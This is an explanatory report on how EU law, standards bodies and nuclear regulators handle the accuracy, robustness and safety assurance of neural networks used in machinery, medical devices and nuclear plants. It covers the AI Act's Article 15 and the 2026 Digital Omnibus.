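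Checks on outputs have to allow for momentum. An arm moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop, so if a monitor reacts only when the arm reaches the boundary, the arm will overshoot by half a metre. TR 5469 suggests calculating a region within which the conventional controller can always keep the machine safe, and switching to that controller before the machine leaves the region. Such regions tend to be smaller than necessary, so the machine may stop when there is no danger.

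### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. One of its strictest categories covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must take part in assessing these components, even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. Makers of many other machines may assess their own products.

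The Regulation also bars the control system of machinery with self-evolving behaviour from making the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Software that ensures a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time. None of these rules sets an accuracy or robustness figure.

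The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term suggests a network that keeps changing in service, but most safety developers freeze the network before sale, so a manufacturer could argue that it does not evolve. A regulator could reply that the word "partially" and the reference to machine learning are broad enough to include behaviour that arose during training. The broader reading seems better for safety, because freezing a network does not make its behaviour easier to inspect.

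The words "ensuring safety functions" matter just as much, because if the light curtain performs the safety function and the network only warns people, the manufacturer can argue that the network is outside the category. This gives manufacturers a reason to rely less on the network, but also a reason to describe its role optimistically, as with the claim of level D for the hydrogen system. The next section covers how the EU AI Act applies to the same components.

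Designers can get help with the risk assessment from ISO (2021), a technical report on applying the general machinery standard, ISO 12100, to machine learning. CEN (2022), the European edition, gives examples without safety implications, such as packaging robots and precise spraying of weedkiller. Its example with safety implications is a guided vehicle that operates in an unfenced area.

### Nuclear regulators and the missing reliability figure

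The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, supported trials of AI in a regulatory sandbox in 2023 and published its general approach to AI in April 2024. That September it issued a joint paper with its American and Canadian counterparts, offering non-binding considerations for developers of AI for nuclear applications. In a passage that Adelard quotes, the three regulators warn that operators may constantly second-guess an AI system, or trust it so completely that their checking becomes useless. They suggest safeguards such as traditional software, better training, and alarms for questionable performance.

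Adelard's study for ONR, completed in March 2026, concludes that it is "currently infeasible" for an AI component to achieve the same reliability as conventional software, but gives no figure for what an AI component could achieve. The 2024 joint paper does not set one either. For comparison, the reliability claimed for Sizewell B's conventional protection software was one failure in 1,000 demands.

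Britain's usual justification for nuclear software has two parts, and Adelard finds both difficult to apply to AI. The first is evidence that the developers followed good practice throughout, but good practice for networks is still changing, and following it removes fewer faults than it does in conventional software. The second is an independent examination of the finished system, which for a network means mostly testing it without being able to inspect how it works. Adelard adds that retraining can alter the network's behaviour on any input, so almost every update requires full revalidation.

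AI may still be allowed on nuclear sites when its reliability has not been demonstrated. British law requires operators to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and Adelard describes several ways to justify a system on that basis. The operator can show that any AI failure would be harmless, that other equipment or people would prevent harm, or that the AI removes a larger risk than it creates. For example, a robot might spare workers from radiation, provided that recovering it after a breakdown would not expose them to more.

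The first of these arguments could apply to a network that adjusts a plant's settings within a safe range. But Adelard observes that a random number generator restricted to the same range would be equally safe. The operator therefore also has to show that the network does the job better than conventional equipment. This requires evidence about its accuracy, though much less than if safety depended on it.

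Adelard recommends developing assurance methods first for AI that informs or advises operators or has limited control, and later for fully autonomous systems. It considers human approval of key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses. However, it warns that organisations often put a person in the loop to absorb liability for errors the person has little chance of noticing.

Even a modest numerical limit would help designers. If regulators credited a well-tested network with failing no more than once in ten demands, designers could count it as a small additional barrier. Thirty independent demands without a failure would support that figure. Adelard objects to such calculations because it is hard to show that the tests represent the network's enormous range of possible inputs. This is a strong argument against claims of one failure in 10,000 demands, but a weaker one against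 claims of one in ten, because varied trials would usually reveal a failure rate above 10 per cent.

### Whether a simple backup removes the benefit

The factory seems to need the network only if the light curtain is not reliable enough by itself, and in that case safety depends on the network. TR 5469 acknowledges a similar problem with simple safety limits, because they can restrict a network so much that its behaviour "mimics the limiter itself". Adelard likewise finds that the easier an AI system's outputs are to monitor, the more of its benefit the operator gives up.

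A network can still provide benefits that need no safety credit. Suppose ten people an hour walk into the curtain by mistake, and each time this stops production for a minute. If the network warns people as they approach and eight of them turn back, lost production falls from ten minutes an hour to two. The safety claim still depends on the curtain, and a missed warning leads only to an unnecessary stop. False warnings would reduce the benefit, particularly if workers began to ignore them.

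A network can also be useful without much reliance on it when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a network could propose thousands of designs for a component, and conventional software could test each one before anyone builds it. Adelard notes that such a network may be worth using even if most of its proposals fail. Similarly, engineers can first run a planned sequence of robot movements on a simulated copy of the plant. The check must itself be reliable, because a network searching for the best score may find designs that score well only because of errors in the simulation.

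The objection is strongest where only the network can recognise the danger. In an open hall, a guided vehicle can carry a laser scanner that stops it for any obstacle. This protects people well, but the vehicle also stops for every stray box, so it might hardly move in a crowded hall. If the manufacturer lets the network override the scanner when it classifies an obstacle as a box, the vehicle moves more freely, but a person whom the network mistakes for a box loses the scanner's protection. The network is then at usage level A1, and the manufacturer has to show how often the network makes that mistake.

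## The EU AI Act: a legal duty of accuracy and robustness without numbers

A manufacturer who lets a neural network overrule a vehicle's laser scanner has to decide how often the network may mistake a person for a box. EU law will soon make that decision a legal duty, without setting a figure. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets accuracy, robustness and data quality requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In July 2026, their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements and changed how they apply to machinery, but left the article on accuracy and robustness unchanged.

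### Which networks are high-risk

Under Article 6(1), a network is high-risk if two conditions hold. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or itself be such a product, such as eye-screening software. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, decides what the intended purpose is. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, quality control or performance do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

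A network that cuts the factory robot's power when it detects a person is clearly a safety component, while one that only warns people before they walk into the light curtain probably is not. The network that overrides the laser scanner exists to keep production moving, but it is a safety component because its failure could injure somebody. If only a network's purpose counted, a manufacturer could avoid the requirements by describing that purpose carefully.

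Because of the condition about outside assessment, the dispute over "self-evolving" machinery components may also affect which networks are high-risk under the AI Act. If a network frozen before sale does not count as self-evolving, its manufacturer may not need an outside assessment, and the network may then not be high-risk. The Omnibus does not settle this. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, state only that manufacturers keep any right they already have to rely on harmonised standards instead of a notified body.

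### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (European Commission, *Article 15*) and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The Act defines dozens of terms, but not accuracy or robustness. Providers must judge what is appropriate from the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

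"Consistently" is also hard to apply without a tolerance. Suppose a company tests its eye-screening software every year on 200 patients with the disease, and the sensitivity falls from 87 to 83 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The company would need about 610 such patients each year for a fall of this size to be statistically significant. The Act does not specify how large a fall counts as inconsistent, or how certain the company must be that it has occurred.

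Paragraph 2 gives the Commission the task of encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods, which a later part of this section covers.

Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare the levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The provider chooses the metrics, and the choice can hide a weakness. For example, the invented fog detector from the ISO/IEC 24029 example was 99 per cent accurate in moderate fog but missed one person in 40. Article 13 helps by requiring the instructions to cover robustness, foreseeable circumstances that could affect performance and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. An assessor could use this last item to demand separate figures for kneeling technicians or patients over 75.

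Customers receive these declarations, but the public may not. The test reports go into technical documentation for authorities and notified bodies. The Act's public database covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it does not include safety components of products. Researchers comparing competing devices will still depend largely on what manufacturers choose to publish.

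Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which sounds much stricter than "appropriate". Taken literally, this would conflict with the duty of accuracy, since training a network to withstand disturbances can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A sensible reading is that providers must balance resilience against accuracy according to the system's intended purpose, but the Act contains no method for doing so.

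Under the same paragraph, providers can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A light curtain that stops the robot when the camera fails can therefore count towards compliance. The duty applies to the AI system, so a provider need not make the network itself robust to every disturbance. Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning.

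Paragraph 5 covers attacks, including corrupted training data and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) relates paragraph 4 to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness and paragraph 5 to adversarial robustness. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats both as robustness, so a provider who follows it will have to sort the results between the two paragraphs.

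That classification matters because, under the Omnibus, a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. An assessment designed mainly for software vulnerabilities could therefore cover the risk of somebody fooling a camera with a printed pattern. Whether assessors then test the network itself by attacking it will depend on how thoroughly they interpret the Cyber Resilience Act.

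Unlike Article 15, the risk management article (Article 9) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. They therefore can't lawfully choose the thresholds after seeing the final result. Providers still choose the values, and Article 9 does not require a confidence bound.

### What Article 10 requires of the data

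Article 10 requires training, validation and testing datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties, including for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required the data to be free of errors and complete. No large dataset could have met that requirement, since about 6 per cent of the images even in ImageNet's test set were mislabelled. The final wording is achievable but sets no limit that an assessor can enforce. If 2 per cent of a test set's labels are wrong, the provider can argue that further checking was impracticable, although errors at that rate can hide a tenfold difference between two networks.

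Providers must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and this may require sensitive data. For example, evaluators need to know patients' ethnicity to discover that an eye-screening system finds fewer cases among black patients than white patients, as one in London did. The Omnibus moves the permission to process such data into a new Article 4a and extends it beyond providers of high-risk systems. The processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate.

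The provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. A company that corrects a difference in performance between ethnic groups may therefore lose the data it needs to check whether the next version brings the difference back, unless another legal basis allows it to keep them. An independently held reference dataset would avoid much of this difficulty.

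### How the duties reach each industry

The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, together with the product's own law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products in Section B. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend each sector's laws so that its rule-makers have to consider the requirements.

| Product | How Articles 10 and 15 take effect | Date |
|---|---|---|
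| Medical devices (Section A) | Directly, alongside device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery (Section B since July 2026) | The Commission must add requirements that reflect them to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft and air traffic systems (Section B) | The Commission must take them into account when it makes aviation rules | None for the resulting rules |
| Cars (Section B) | The same, under vehicle law | None for the resulting rules |

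Article 108, the clause for aviation, originally covered rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The Omnibus added rules on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. EU legislators want the Commission to respect aviation's technical features and leave its existing approval system alone. EASA's proposed specifications are the first attempt to carry this out.

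An obligation to take a requirement into account is weaker than an obligation to comply with it, so the Commission could conclude that a duty to declare accuracy makes little sense for a component that airlines never buy separately. The instruction for machinery is firmer, because the new requirements must reflect those of the AI Act and provide a consistent level of protection. But copying the word "appropriate" from the AI Act into the sectoral rules would satisfy both instructions, so neither guarantees a numerical target for any sector.

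Annex I does not list nuclear plants. However, a network used as a safety component in the supply of electricity can be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses instead of products. This might bring some networks in nuclear plants under the Act. The requirements for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, earlier than those for Annex I products.

### What the Omnibus did to the dates

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for safety components and products. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The clauses that amend sector laws, including Article 108, already apply.

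The European Parliament and Council of the EU justify the delay in the recitals by citing the late arrival of standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The law firm Freshfields also considered the original date impractical, because the harmonised standards would not be ready. Without them, every provider and notified body would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" means.

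Many products will not have to meet the requirements even after the deadline, because a system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, this exemption applies to the whole type and model, so selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same design. A company that launches an eye-screening device in July 2028 could sell the same design in 2035 without meeting Article 15.

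The exemption means companies don't have to withdraw useful products immediately, but it could also discourage retraining. If the company improves the network for older patients and the authorities regard that as a significant change of design, the whole device has to comply, which the company could avoid by leaving the network as it is. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining alone is a significant change.

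The Machinery Regulation applies to AI-enabled machinery from 20 January 2027, but the Commission has until August 2028 to add the requirements based on the AI Act. Until then, only the Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour and safety functions will apply. Once the additions take effect, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until the machinery sector has its own.

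### The unfinished dispute over medical devices

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law that would also move devices to Section B. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that AI devices would then remain within the Act's scope but no longer be subject to its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could later adopt specific rules for them. Parliament's negotiators sought a similar change in the Omnibus.

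Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that such devices would keep the label "high-risk" without meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not fill the gap. The industry association MedTech Europe wanted a single route to approval instead of parallel requirements. It reports that the Council, which represents the member states, prevailed. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* records that medical devices stayed in Section A under the agreement of 7 May 2026.

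Even after the agreement, the European Parliament and the Council still have to decide on the Commission's reform of device law (European Parliament, 2025). Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely retained the Commission's text. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection companies that earn money from independent assessments, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such assessments could create new risks for patients.

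The move would probably change accuracy requirements less than either side suggests. Device law already requires manufacturers to show that a device performs as intended, and neither law sets a minimum sensitivity. The larger loss would be Article 10, because device law has no close equivalent to its rules on training data. The uneven results of the eye-screening systems suggest that such rules matter.

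The AI Act's requirements may shrink even for products in Section A. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it may limit duties under the Act because a product's own law provides equivalent protection. For Article 15, the Commission will have to compare an "appropriate" level of accuracy with the level required under device law. Because neither law sets a number, the Commission can compare only procedures.

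### The standards that are meant to fill in the details

The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to make the requirements workable. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, began in June 2021 and, according to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, brings together more than 300 experts from over 20 countries in five working groups. Its most relevant drafts here are prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness as part of a framework on trustworthy AI, and prEN 18284, which covers the quality and governance of datasets. Both were still in preparation when the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

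A system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the authorities can still act against a compliant system that turns out to be dangerous. In practice, though, a notified body will probably ask first whether the provider followed the standard.

The Commission's 2023 request makes a general threshold unlikely. The Commission uses "accuracy" broadly, to mean how well a system performs its task, and warns against confusing this with the statistical measure of the same name. It asks for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy and help providers declare their metrics. It asks for tools and metrics that measure accuracy against defined levels only in justified cases, for particular kinds of system. JTC 21 could therefore fulfil the request without setting a maximum miss rate for robot cameras.

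The committee missed the request's April 2025 deadline, partly because the task was difficult. It could not simply adopt existing international standards, because these mostly help an organisation manage its own risks and objectives, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. It also had to find wording that suits both recruitment software and surgical robots, and that hundreds of experts would accept.

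In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the work by letting small groups finish the most delayed drafts and by publishing standards after a successful public enquiry without a further formal vote. Omitting the vote saves months but removes a chance to object to the final text. The Omnibus has since added to the workload by requiring the Commission to request further standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law covering their products together. These are to build on the standards that are already late.

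### Measurement methods under Article 15(2)

A standard can require providers to measure robustness only if a reliable way to measure it exists. Article 15(2) therefore requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes (national laboratories responsible for units and measurement) to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require providers to use the results. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, so it covers resistance to adversarial attacks only if that counts as robustness or another relevant performance measure.

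*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reviews about a hundred studies of the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. The problems included biased or badly documented datasets, test data that had leaked into training, and scores that were poor guides to performance in real use. The review is valuable preparation because it explains why a regulator should distrust a weak benchmark, but it does not provide a better one.

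France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, has offered certification for AI since 2021, before the Act existed. Like most of the standards discussed so far, its certificate covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its systems, and does not confirm that a system reached a particular miss rate. The EU and its member states also fund facilities where developers can test AI for health care, manufacturing, farming and cities. Developers can get good measurements there but still not know what result would be sufficient.

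Metrology could contribute methods for reporting measurement uncertainty, which standards committees have neglected. A laboratory that calibrates a weighing scale reports how far the reading may be from the true weight. If a benchmark for cameras did the same, a declared miss rate of 1 per cent would come with the number of independent people tested, an estimate of labelling errors and an upper confidence bound. Such benchmarks would make declarations under Article 15(3) comparable even if nobody agreed on a threshold.

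### Whether "appropriate" leaves too much to others

Critics object that deciding how many errors are acceptable is a value judgment, and that elected lawmakers have handed it to private committees. For the robot camera, someone has to weigh missed people against needless stops. Engineers can calculate how much reducing one increases the other, but their expertise does not entitle them to choose the balance for everyone affected.

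*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes three ways standards bodies can handle such questions. They can answer the questions themselves, but they lack democratic legitimacy and tend to exclude people without technical expertise. They can follow existing consensus, which leaves the hard questions to developers and may give a false sense of safety. The paper recommends the third way, in which standards require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, so that people with the legal authority to decide have the information they need.

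The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 takes the second course, since it requires a threshold but lets the developer set it. If prEN 18229-2 did the same, Parliament would have left the choice of threshold to the committee, the committee would have left it to the manufacturer, and a manufacturer that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the law.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue that a more basic problem is the mismatch between legal terms and those of machine learning. A committee must define robustness before it can decide how much is appropriate, and the definition affects which failures count. If robustness covers only noise and faults, a camera that fails on unfamiliar clothing might pass. They aim to help the people who write standards, guidelines and benchmarks, so they argue more for clearer terms than for a number in the Act.

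There is a strong case for leaving numbers out of the Act itself. If it had required every high-risk system to be right 95 per cent of the time, the robot camera could miss one person in 20, which would be unacceptable. IDx-DR, with a sensitivity of 87 per cent, would be illegal despite its likely benefits. A limit based on the attack tests of 2024 could soon have become too lenient, and amending EU legislation takes years.

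This shows that no single number suits every system, but a number may still suit a particular use. Authorities already rely on some, such as the trial goals for IDx-DR, the minimums for England's graders and the model driver's reaction time in UN Regulation 157. Each concerns a narrow task, and officials can revise it without amending a general law.

The EU can do the same. If suitable standards do not arrive, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of compliance as standards but come from a public authority. It can also put specific limits in the machinery requirements due by August 2028. For cameras that protect people from robots, either text could set a maximum miss rate for each integrity level, with an upper confidence bound and separate results for people who are crouching or partly hidden. Manufacturers would still choose the network and the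 training data, but they would no longer decide what miss rate is acceptable.
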